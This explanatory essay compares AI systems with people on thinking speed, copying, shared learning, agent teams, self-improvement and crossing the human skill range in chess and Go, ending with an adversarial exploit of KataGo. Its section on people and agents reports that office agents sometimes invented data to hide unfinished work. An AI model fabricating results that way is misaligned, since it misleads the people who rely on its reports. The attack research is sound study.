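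Zheng and Meister think the impression of such a stream is an illusion. A person could do any of about a thousand things in the next second, which feels like doing them all at once, but she does them one after another. Even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves in turn. Nobody has explained this limit. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person produces. Scientific American reports that Zheng and Meister want to know why the prefrontal cortex, a region that helps to control behaviour, has billions of neurons but processes only 10 bits a second. They suspect the answer involves the brain's need to switch often between tasks and to combine information from different circuits, but nobody has tested this.

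By the same measure, a language model that writes 100 tokens a second (about 75 words, or 375 characters) produces roughly 375 bits a second. A model that writes 1,000 tokens a second produces nearly 4 kilobits a second. Zheng and Meister expected machines to think at kilobits a second, and by this measure the fastest ones already do.

### A year's thought in three days

In early 2026, commercial services ran most frontier models at roughly 50 to 150 tokens a second. Specialised hardware is much faster. In May 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that measures AI services, recorded over 2,500 tokens a second for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on Cerebras chips, and about 1,000 on Nvidia's. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller version of its programming model, and said it wrote more than 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware.

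Suppose a person thinks in words, at 150 a minute, about the speed of ordinary speech, for a working year of 2,000 hours. That comes to 18 million words, or 24 million tokens. The table shows how long a single instance of a model would take to write that many.

| Speed of the model | Time for 24 million tokens | Speed relative to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens a second | 5.6 days | 15 times |
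| 100 tokens a second | 2.8 days | 30 times |
| 1,000 tokens a second | 6.7 hours | 300 times |
| 2,500 tokens a second | 2.7 hours | 750 times |

The last column compares hours of work, but a model can also run through nights and weekends. A calendar year has more than four times as many hours as a working year, so at 100 tokens a second, a model could write as many words in one year as a person would in about 130 working years. Sotala notes that even a 10 percent speed advantage amounts to more than an extra month each year.

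The calculation assumes that a token of machine reasoning is worth as much as the same amount of human thought in words. That is doubtful, and it could overstate or understate the machine's advantage. Models often write hundreds of words to reach a conclusion that a person would see at once. If a model needs ten tokens for every one of the person's, its advantage at 100 tokens a second falls from 30 times to three, and if it needs thirty, the advantage is gone. But people's words also vary in value, and few people think productively for all of their 2,000 hours.

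The figure of 150 words a minute is even less certain. In 1990, the psychologist Rodney Korba asked people to solve problems silently and then write out in full what they had said to themselves. Because inner speech is highly condensed, the written versions implied a rate of over 4,000 words a minute, or about 90 tokens a second, which is nearly as fast as a typical model. That rate is likely too high, because people probably added words afterwards when they had to explain themselves. Word counts also miss thinking done without words, such as an engineer imagining a part rotating. When Christopher Heavey and Russell Hurlburt interrupted students at random moments in a 2008 study, they found inner speech in only about a quarter of the samples.

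Reading is a clearer case, because people and machines take in the same text. A person who reads 240 words a minute needs about seven hours for a novel of 100,000 words. A language model can usually take it in within a minute, more than 400 times as fast. The model can process the words in parallel because it has them all from the start, but it has to write its own tokens one at a time.

### What sets a model's speed

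A model writes slowly because the chip running it has to read the model's numbers from memory again for each token. Suppose the model uses 100 billion numbers per token, at one byte each, or 100 gigabytes. Nvidia's B200 chip can read about 8 terabytes a second, so one chip can write at most 80 tokens a second for a single user. At about two operations per number, the chip could do the arithmetic for some 10,000 tokens in that second, so more than 99 percent of its capacity for arithmetic would be idle.

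Engineers can speed this up in several ways. They can use a smaller model, or one that uses only some of its numbers for each token. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, has about 400 billion numbers and uses 17 billion at a time. Engineers can also spread the model over several chips that read their shares simultaneously, but the chips then have to exchange results after each layer, and beyond some point the exchange takes longer than the reading. Cerebras builds a chip the size of a dinner plate and keeps the model's numbers next to the circuits that use them, which makes reading thousands of times faster. In another method, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. When Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues introduced this method in 2023, it made a large model two to three times as fast without changing the quality of its output.

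The company that runs a model often has a reason to keep it slow. Once the chip has read the model's numbers, it can use them for a batch of many customers at once, which makes much better use of its capacity for arithmetic. The cost per token falls steeply, but each customer waits longer because the chip also has to read a separate record of every conversation. Customers who want speed have to pay for smaller batches. In February 2026 Anthropic offered a fast mode for its model Claude Opus 4.6 that ran up to 2.5 times as fast for six times the usual price. At those prices, splitting a job between two ordinary instances, where possible, gets more work done for the money than using a single fast one.

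Tokens per second alone also don't determine how quickly a model answers, because reasoning models write a long series of intermediate steps before they reply. At 100 tokens a second, a model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning takes 200 seconds to reach even a short answer. Developers have used much of the available speed for this reasoning, to get better answers in the same time.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms reduce the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Prices for reaching a given benchmark score have fallen faster, by between five and thirteen times a year, partly because companies compete for customers. Lower prices do not by themselves shorten the wait for a single answer. That requires hardware that reads memory faster, or a model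 that uses fewer numbers or fewer tokens.

### People and agents against the clock

How much faster agents are than people at the same work depends heavily on what researchers count. In 2025 OpenAI compared its models with experienced professionals on GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations that took the professionals about seven hours each on average. The models finished roughly 100 times as fast. OpenAI counted only the time the models spent running and warned that the figure left out the time needed to supervise them, correct their work and fit it into the rest of the job. When OpenAI assumed that an expert would review each result and redo the unsatisfactory ones, the process was only modestly faster than an expert working alone.

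Zora Wang and colleagues found a smaller gap the same year, in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* They recorded people and agents doing the same office tasks, such as data analysis and design, with ordinary software. The agents took 88 percent less time, which made them about eight times as fast. But their work was worse, and they sometimes invented data to cover what they had failed to do. Those cases shouldn't count as faster work, because the task wasn't properly done.

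Tests with a fixed time limit avoid this problem because they compare the quality of what each side has achieved by the deadline. In 2024, METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, did this with RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended tasks in AI research engineering. Given two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast, which gave them an early lead, but they then stopped improving. The experts made better use of additional time. With eight hours they narrowly passed the agents, and with 32 hours, split over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents.

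Those agents used models from 2024, and later models can sustain work on long projects. Genewein and colleagues report that in 2026 AI translated Bun, a software project of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. At about ten tokens a line, a single instance producing 100 tokens a second could have written out the new version in 14 hours. The rest of the time presumably went on reading, reasoning, testing and repairs. A person working alone would probably have needed a year or more, but it is hard to infer the speed of one agent from such a project because developers can use many at once.

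Agents also lose time whenever they wait for somebody. If an agent works 30 times as fast as its supervisor, waiting ten minutes for her answer is like a person waiting five hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, apply this comparison to a whole society. If technology advanced ten times as fast and people did not speed up, it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. They expect the speed of human brains and the schedules of institutions to delay important decisions, even with AI advisers. Companies could avoid such delays by letting agents decide more for themselves, but they would catch fewer of the agents' mistakes.

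### What extra thinking time buys

At some tasks, acting faster directly improves performance. In StarCraft, players give orders continuously, and Zheng and Meister note that tournament organisers let programs compete against people only if the programs are slowed to a human rate of action. At most tasks, speed improves the result only if the machine can use the saved time to think more.

Board games show how much extra thinking time can improve a machine's play. Players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating, on which a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91 percent. DeepMind reported in 2017 that the neural network of its Go program AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 3,055, the level of a strong professional, when it chose each move immediately. When the program could spend five seconds a move searching through possible continuations, its rating was 5,185, far above that of any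 human player.

Extra thinking time helps a chess engine less when it already has longer to think. Chess enthusiasts have played long series of games in which an engine faces a copy of itself that has twice as long to think. The copy with more time typically gains well over 100 rating points when games last a few seconds, but only about 50 when they last much longer. At 50 points per doubling, thirty times as much thinking time adds about 245 points, which gives an expected score of 80 percent against the original. Three hundred times as much adds about 410 points, for an expected score of 91 percent. But 410 points is less than a third of the gap between an ordinary club player and the world champion, so if people gained at the same rate, a club player with 300 times as long to think would remain far below the champion.

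Strong chess players lose little of their strength when they have to hurry. In 1996 Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon studied exhibition matches in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played four to eight strong opponents at once. He had a fraction of the usual time for each game, yet performed only about 100 points below his normal rating. Gobet and Simon concluded that he owed most of his strength to recognising familiar patterns rather than to calculating far ahead. The writer Vernor Vinge also questioned how much speed alone can achieve, asking in 1993 whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

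Training and thinking time can partly replace one another. In 2021, Andy Jones trained programs of different sizes to play the board game Hex and found that a program given ten times as much computation in training could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search during play. For a system that will answer millions of questions, extra training is usually cheaper than longer thinking on each question.

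Reasoning models follow a similar pattern. OpenAI introduced its first, o1, in 2024. Its accuracy on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose by a roughly constant amount each time the computation for thinking was multiplied by the same factor. With this pattern, going from one minute to ten helps as much as going from ten minutes to a hundred. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues tested the effect of time more directly in *s1* (2025). Whenever their model was about to stop reasoning, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. Its score on 30 AIME problems rose from 50 to 57 percent, a gain of two problems, and then levelled off. When they did this too often, the model began to repeat itself.

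More thinking can even make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Gema and colleagues gave models simple questions with irrelevant details. One question said that someone has an apple and an orange, mentioned a probability, and asked how many fruits they have. Some models became less accurate the longer they reasoned, because they tried to use the probability.

Extra time seems to help most where a system can test whether an idea is good. A chess program can follow a line of play until somebody loses a piece, and a mathematician's program can check each step of a proof. A system that advises a company on whether to enter a new market has no such test. After an hour it may have more arguments on each side, but it has no new evidence about the customers.

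Even where returns diminish in this way, falling costs can produce steady progress. If the cost of computation falls fourfold a year, the same money buys two more doublings of computation each year, which would add about 100 points in long chess games. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether capabilities in general will grow this slowly or in proportion to computation, and so exponentially.

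## What do copying, shared learning and redesign add?

An agent that thinks thirty times as fast as a person is still one worker. Copying, larger memories, shared learning and redesign might take machines further beyond people than speed alone would. How much further depends largely on whether many similar minds can achieve more than one mind can.

### Copying a trained skill

People usually need two or three decades before they can do productive work, and Sotala cites estimates that raising a child in the United States costs between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years. A trained model with 100 billion numbers, at one byte each, takes up 100 gigabytes, and a company can load it onto another machine in minutes. The copy has the whole skill from the start, however much the original training cost, whereas a human pupil has to practise even when the teacher knows the best method.

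A copy can also include what an instance has taken in during its current job. For example, if an agent has spent an hour reading the code of a large program, a developer can save its state and start twenty agents from it, each with a different bug to fix. Sotala describes a more exotic version that Carl Shulman proposed for emulated brains. The operator saves an emulation while it is rested and motivated, then returns to the saved version whenever the running one gets tired.

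Copying one skill is harder than copying a whole mind. Sotala suggests that digital minds could exchange skills as self-contained modules, to the extent that skills can be separated this way. Developers already do something similar with adapters, small sets of extra numbers that tune a model for one job. But an adapter generally works only with the model it was made for. Bostrom similarly cautions, in the passage AI Impacts reprints, that minds can easily swap what they know only if they store it in the same format, and that the first brain emulations would not.

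Machines can have much larger memories too. Bostrom puts human working memory at four or five chunks, whereas several current models accept a million tokens of input, or about 750,000 words. The gap is smaller than it looks, because one chunk can stand for a great deal that a person already knows. Genewein and colleagues also say that today's models handle very long inputs poorly. For long-term memory, Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits, 1/800 the size of the 100-gigabyte model. That estimate is based on how much people retain in memory tests, and the physical capacity of their synapses is probably far greater.

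### How many copies could run at once?

A company can use the hardware that trained a model to run copies of it. Suppose that training a hypothetical model takes 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations over 100 days (8.64 million seconds). The finished model needs 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per token, and each copy writes 100 tokens a second.

Hardware: 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 5.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second  
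One instance: 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 100 = 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second  
Number of instances: 5.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> ÷ (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 2.9 million

This is the ideal case, in which the chips do as many operations a second when running the model as they did in training. In practice they do fewer, because they are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory. Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI, assumed in October 2025 that running a model uses between 5 and 30 percent of the chips' peak capacity. If training used 50 percent, the hardware could run between 290,000 and 1.7 million instances. The lower figure, a tenth of the ideal, is more realistic at 100 tokens a second, because generating text that fast requires small batches of requests.

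One instance may do more work in a day than one person. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in 2025, typically needs between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens. An instance that writes 100 tokens a second around the clock produces 8.64 million tokens a day, enough for about one to eleven days of human work. The 290,000 instances could therefore do the work of roughly 300,000 to 3 million people, but only on tasks the model can do.

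Epoch AI combined this method with an estimate based on the speed of human thought and concluded that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million such "digital workers", with a 90 percent interval of 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, Carlsmith's figure for a brain, gives only about 100,000.

Forecasts for the next few years are larger. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects that by about 2027 the resources used to train a model could run millions of instances of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Fortune (2026) reports that his essay compares the result to a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel laureates. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 percent of its computing power to run about a million copies at 50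 times human thinking speed. That prediction assumes large improvements in algorithms.

Copying makes expensive training worthwhile, because a company pays for it once and every copy benefits. Epoch AI describe this with a formula in which output is proportional to *I* × *T<sup>c</sup>*, where *I* is the computation spent on running copies, *T* is the computation spent on training, and *c* is around 1, though very uncertain. If *c* is 1, doubling both kinds of computation doubles the number of copies and makes each one twice as efficient, so output rises fourfold. Output stops rising this fast once further training no longer reduces the computation that a task needs. The formula also assumes that twice as many copies produce twice as much, which is reasonable for answering customers' questions but much less so for proving one theorem.

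### Hinton's argument about sharing what copies learn

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the ability to share learning is a major reason digital minds may surpass ours. Two identical copies of a model can study different material and then combine their learning by averaging the changes to their connection strengths. People cannot do this because every brain has different connections, so a change that helps one brain would be useless in another. They have to share what they know in words, which convey only about 39 bits a second.

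The method is standard in training. Suppose *N* copies start with the same numbers, *w*. Each copy works through its own batch of text and calculates a gradient, *g<sub>i</sub>*, which is a list of how its error would change if each number changed slightly. The computers average these lists, and every copy makes the same adjustment:

*w* → *w* − η × (*g*<sub>1</sub> + *g*<sub>2</sub> + … + *g<sub>N</sub>*) / *N*

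Here η sets the size of the step. Afterwards the copies are identical again, and each has changed exactly as if it had processed all *N* batches itself before making one adjustment. For a model with 100 billion numbers at 16 bits each, one such list contains 1.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, which would take someone speaking at 39 bits a second about 1,300 years to read out.

That comparison greatly exaggerates the difference in useful information. Much of a gradient is noise or repetition, and engineers can often compress it more than a hundredfold with little effect on training. The sentence "the bridge is closed" carries few bits, but it may change a driver's whole plan because she already knows the roads. Even so, a person would need many lifetimes to hear everything that thousands of copies read during one training run, and each copy benefits from all of it.

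Averaging also has limits, because a hundred batches still produce only one adjustment, although a more reliable one. In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI showed that beyond a certain batch size, which depends on the task, adding more copies barely speeds up training. A lesson that only one copy in a thousand encounters also gets a thousandth of the weight in the average.

The copies must also stay similar. Two models that start from different random numbers may store the same skill in different places, and averaging them usually produces a model much worse than either. Copies with a common starting point can train separately for a while before they are combined. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2023 that eight groups of chips could each train for 500 steps before combining their results and still match the performance of groups that combined them at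 every step.

Deployed models mostly don't share their learning in this way. Genewein and colleagues note that companies freeze a model's numbers when training ends. If one instance works out how to fix an obscure bug, another instance that later encounters the same bug can't use the fix unless somebody passes it on. Bostrom imagined a billion copies synchronising every hour, so that each would gain whatever the others had just learned. Some narrow products do get frequent updates. In 2025 the software company Cursor said it was retraining its code-completion model several times a day, based on which suggestions programmers accepted.

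Companies can also save records of their agents' work and train the next model on them. Genewein and colleagues warn that records of someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn from. For example, a doctor may choose an unusual treatment because of something the patient told her privately. A learner who sees only the notes may copy the treatment and give it to the wrong patients. Agents can also write what they learn in files that other agents can read. This is closer to human culture than to Hinton's averaging, though a model reads the files far faster than a person would.

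### Many attempts at one problem

The simplest way to use many copies is to give them all the same problem and keep the best answer. A model normally makes some random choices as it writes, so the attempts differ. If each attempt independently has probability *p* of being correct, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts is correct is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a 1 percent chance per attempt, 100 attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one correct answer, and 500 give more than 99 percent.

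Real problems differ in difficulty, so the gains are smaller. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that solves problems from the MATH collection 27 percent of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would produce at least one correct answer for 96 percent of them. The actual figure is 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

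With enough attempts, even this small model finds a correct answer to nearly every problem. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that the share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose from 82.9 percent after 100 attempts to 98.44 percent after 10,000. But someone has to choose which answer to submit. When a majority vote or a model trained to score answers made the choice, the best improvement over the same range was from 40.50 to 41.41 percent. The extra attempts were therefore almost no use without a better way to recognise a correct answer.

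Iyengar shows how the quality of the checker limits success. Suppose it accepts a share τ of correct answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, and the system picks at random among the answers it accepts. As the number of attempts grows, the chance of submitting a correct answer approaches

*p*τ / (*p*τ + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The table applies this formula to a checker that accepts every correct answer.

| Chance that one attempt is correct | Wrong answers that the checker accepts | Highest possible success rate |
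|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 53% |
| 10% | 1% | 92% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |

A checker that is good enough for easy problems may be useless for hard ones, because wrong answers to hard problems vastly outnumber correct ones. A program such as Lean almost never accepts an invalid proof, so a mathematician can benefit from thousands of attempts, provided the statement being proved is the intended one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that unit tests, which run a program on selected examples, let some faulty programs through. Nobody has an automatic test for a legal strategy or a business plan.

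Using several language models as judges is not necessarily better than using one. Iyengar finds that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems are accepted by at least six of eight models. A majority vote can be worse than a single judge because it may increase the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. This happened on the mathematics problems, but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

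A vote among the attempts has a different weakness. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts* that as the number of attempts grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. If a model gives the correct answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, a vote among a thousand attempts is almost always wrong. They find that such votes usually settle within a few dozen attempts.

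Human groups face a similar problem, since having more people to learn from may help only if learners can tell whose work is best. But people in a large group differ in experience and training much more than copies of one model do.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

The value of a second opinion depends on whether the second person makes different mistakes. Bay and Yearick use a formula from survey statistics to express this. If *n* estimates are equally reliable and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

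*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. As *n* grows, this approaches 1/ρ. Bay and Yearick apply it to measuring how accurate a model is, where a correlation of 0.1 means that no number of attempts is worth more than ten independent ones. The same formula applies when forecasters average their predictions.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, even though three different companies trained them. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The table shows what these correlations would mean for groups of different sizes, using 0.2 for people.

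| Number of forecasters | Equivalent independent people | Equivalent independent models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 1.3 |

The comparison may be unfair to the models. If three forecasters all give an event a 70 percent chance and it does not happen, they have the same error, even if 70 percent was the best possible forecast. Some of the correlation between their errors therefore comes from events nobody could have predicted. This is true of people too, but the figure for people comes from earlier research on other forecasts, where unpredictable events may have mattered less.

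Other tests find that models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they often chose the same wrong answer. Two related models from Meta did so 97 percent of the time. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. If that pattern continues, adding a second model will help less as models improve.

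This matters for Amodei's comparison with 50 million Nobel laureates. Real laureates would include chemists, economists and novelists who had spent their lives on different subjects, while 50 million instances of one model would have the same knowledge and mostly the same blind spots. Developers can vary the instances by giving them different instructions, tools or reading material. Genewein and colleagues think much of the specialisation among today's agents is superficial, and that groups of agents now gain mostly from working in parallel. They consider it an open question whether near-identical models can achieve the kind of combined intelligence that people get from having different specialties.

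### Teams of agents

Parallel work can still save a great deal of time when a job divides into parts. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, under which *n* workers speed up a job by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

where *f* is the share of the job that they can do in parallel. If *f* is 95 percent, ten workers finish about seven times as fast as one. A thousand finish about twenty times as fast, and no number of workers can do better than that, because the last 5 percent has to happen in sequence. Sotala adds an important qualification from John Gustafson, who observed that people often use extra computers to tackle a larger problem rather than to finish the same one sooner. A thousand agents might search twenty times as many scientific papers, for instance, without needing a longer final discussion.

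Bostrom expects copies to cooperate better than people do. People in a group have conflicts of interest and may leave the hard work to others, but a "copy clan" with a single shared goal would avoid these problems. Genewein and colleagues add that artificial managers could communicate directly with every member of a huge organisation, reducing the need for layers of middle management. Both advantages are plausible, but agents with a shared goal would still need to find out what the others have already done.

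*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, giving each arrangement the same tools, instructions and total computation. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8 percent higher than a single agent. On planning in a game, where each step depends on the ones before, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 percent lower than a single agent. On web browsing, the best team scored only 9.2 percent higher.

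One reason for the losses is that a team has to condense its work into messages, which leave out details that a single agent would keep in its full record. Agents that work independently may also pass on their mistakes unchecked. By Kim and colleagues' measure, independent teams amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for teams with a coordinator that checked the results.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could do more than about 45 percent of the tasks. If that pattern holds, large collectives of very capable agents would tend to have no advantage over a single agent. But their statistical model explained only 37 percent of the variation in performance, so the threshold is uncertain. Because every arrangement had the same budget, the experiment shows how best to divide a fixed amount of computation. A company that adds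 agents and pays for the extra computation may still gain.

Larger teams also spend more effort on coordination. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight kinds of web application. Tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight members and then rose, while total tokens rose throughout. Wu and colleagues conclude that eight is the efficient size for this work. That conclusion is weak, because an agent uses fewer tokens when it has less to do, and token counts don't show whether larger teams built better software.

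The translation of Bun shows what a large group of AI agents can do when work is easy to divide and check. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, reported that agents had translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. One engineer supervised them, using about 50 workflows. The agents could translate many files in parallel and test their work against the old version of the program, which defined what the new one should do. Sumner's report is not an independent evaluation, since Anthropic, which sells coding agents, had bought Bun in 2025. It is also weak evidence of how such a group would do on a new design, with no finished version to compare against.

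Genewein and colleagues think that millions of human-level AI instances, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would together probably amount to a superintelligence. The experiments so far support this best for work that can be divided among many agents and checked. If a problem needs one new idea, the instances may all miss it for the same reason.

### Redesign and AI that improves AI

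Engineers can avoid that outcome if they can make each instance better. Bostrom gives the example of adding neurons to one region of an emulated brain to see what happens. Doing this to a living person would be far harder and more dangerous. Sotala suggests trying each change on separate copies, testing them for a long time and deleting the ones that get worse.

Better algorithms can matter more than better hardware. Sotala cites a production-planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times as fast in 2003 as in 1988. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and improved algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. But he warns that minds may be hard to improve if intelligence consists of many special tricks with no simple underlying theory. Today's models support that warning to some extent. Engineers can change any number in a model, but they seldom know which numbers to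 change to improve its judgement, so they mostly try new training methods and measure the results.

AI systems now do some of this research. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose and test programs, had found a faster way to do one of the calculations used to train the company's Gemini models. That cut their training time by 1 percent. The saving is small, but it leaves more computing power for developing the next system, which might find further savings. Researchers call this feedback recursive self-improvement.

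In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic had used its own models to rate it. The figure does not measure how much faster the research went. By Amdahl's law, if 26 percent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

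The feedback sustains itself only if each improvement leads to another at least as large. Suppose a 10 percent improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further 4 percent, which in turn produces 1.6 percent, and so on. The improvements fade out after adding up to about 17 percent. If the 10 percent instead produced a further 12, each round would be larger than the last. Cunningham and colleagues found in September 2026 that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Progress still depends on human researchers and on investment in more computing power.

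The feedback could become stronger as AI takes over more of the research. Genewein and colleagues say a company could have twenty times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking computing power from its other work. The number of people working to sustain Moore's law took four decades to grow by about as much. But artificial researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and copying them doesn't add any. AI 2027 forecasts that at the end of 2027 a leading company will use 35 percent of its computing power for experiments, nearly six times as much as for running the researchers.

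## How quickly have machines passed through the human range?

Almost every machine that now beats people at some task was once worse at it than a beginner. The time it took to improve from beginner to champion level shows how wide the range of human skill is compared with the speed of progress. If that time is short, a machine that matches an average person will soon be better than everybody.

### Years from beginner to champion

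Freedom to Tinker (2018), a technology policy blog, gives a simple model for tasks such as recognising faces. People make mistakes at a constant rate, while the machine's error rate falls exponentially, meets the human rate at some date and keeps falling. Since people differ, the machine has to get from a beginner's error rate, *e<sub>b</sub>*, to that of the best person, *e<sub>x</sub>*. If its error rate falls exponentially at a rate *k*, this takes

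ln(*e<sub>b</sub>* / *e<sub>x</sub>*) / *k*

years. For example, if the machine's error rate halves every two years and a beginner makes eight times as many mistakes as the best person, the machine needs six years.

AI Impacts (2020) collected histories of real tasks, three of which are shown in the table, in years. For ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs, "beginner" means an untrained person and "top" means a trained one.

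| Task | First attempts to beginner | Beginner to top or superhuman | Further progress by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 | about 49 | about 11 |
| Go | 0 to 19 | over 30 | 3 |
| ImageNet | over 14 | 3 | 5 |

In the video game StarCraft, machines took about twenty years to get from beginner to high professional level.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) measures how often one of five guesses at an image's label is right. The human range on this test is fairly narrow. The researcher Andrej Karpathy practised on several hundred images, then got about 5 percent of a test sample wrong. The best program's error rate fell from about 16 percent in 2012 to 3.6 percent in 2015, halving roughly every sixteen months.

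These tasks are not typical of cognitive work. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* lists chess, Go, draughts, StarCraft and the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. All of them have right answers or clear winners. Researchers also tend to write histories of crossings that are over or nearly so. Programs have written stories since the 1970s and good novelists are still better, so the crossing time for fiction would be at least fifty years. Leaving out such tasks makes crossings look faster than they usually are, although leaving out arithmetic makes them look slower, because the first electronic computers could already add thousands of times faster than any person.

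### Chess and Go

In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1967 Mac Hack became the first program to play against people in tournaments, and it played at the level of an ordinary club player. Belle reached master level in 1983, and Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in 1988. IBM's Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second, lost a match to Garry Kasparov in 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½.

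Machines were not yet clearly superhuman after one six-game match. Kasparov and his successor Vladimir Kramnik drew matches against other programs in 2002 and 2003, and Kramnik did not lose to Deep Fritz until 2006. Machines therefore spent about a decade close to the world champion's level, but they need not have slowed down to take that long. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives human Elo ratings from about 800 for a beginner to a record of 2,882. Crossing that range in 49 years requires an average gain of about 42 points a year. That is 420 points in a decade, roughly the gap between a new grandmaster's rating and the record.

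Chess programs kept improving. In 2009 a program on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a performance rating of 2,898, although it examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. The best engines are now rated about 3,600 on lists that enthusiasts compile from games between engines. These ratings are only loosely comparable to human ones, but taken at face value they imply that the best human player in history would score less than 2 percent against such an engine, nearly all of it from draws.

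Go was harder for computers than chess because a player has about 250 legal moves at a typical turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and because it is difficult to tell who is ahead. In 2013 the best programs still needed a head start of four stones against strong professionals. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, 4–1 in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) estimates that programs took more than thirty years to go from beginner to superhuman, but the last part, from beating the European champion to beating the top-ranked player, took only nineteen months.

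AlphaGo first learned from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described later in 2017, began with random moves and played only against itself. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after three days and 4.9 million games it beat that version 100–0. A longer, 40-day run used 29 million games. AlphaZero applied the same method to other games. In chess it overtook the engine Stockfish after four hours, and its full training run took nine hours and 44 million games.

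A professional who played ten games a day for fifty years would play 182,500 games. AlphaGo Zero played 27 times that many in three days, and AlphaZero played 241 times that many games of chess in nine hours. AlphaZero used about 5,000 chips to generate its chess games, so a single chip would have needed about five years.

The decades in AI Impacts' histories include the time researchers spent looking for a good method and waiting for faster computers. Once they had both, a new program could cross the human range in a day or two. A field may therefore progress slowly for a long time and then produce a superhuman system very quickly.

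### How an amateur beat a superhuman Go program

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a free Go program that is stronger than any person. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat it. It won by letting KataGo form a ring of stones and then slowly surrounding the ring, which KataGo rated as safe until it was too late to save. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

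KataGo's developers and others have tried to remove the weakness. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on positions that contain such rings, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but none stopped newly trained attackers, most of which found new versions of the same trick.

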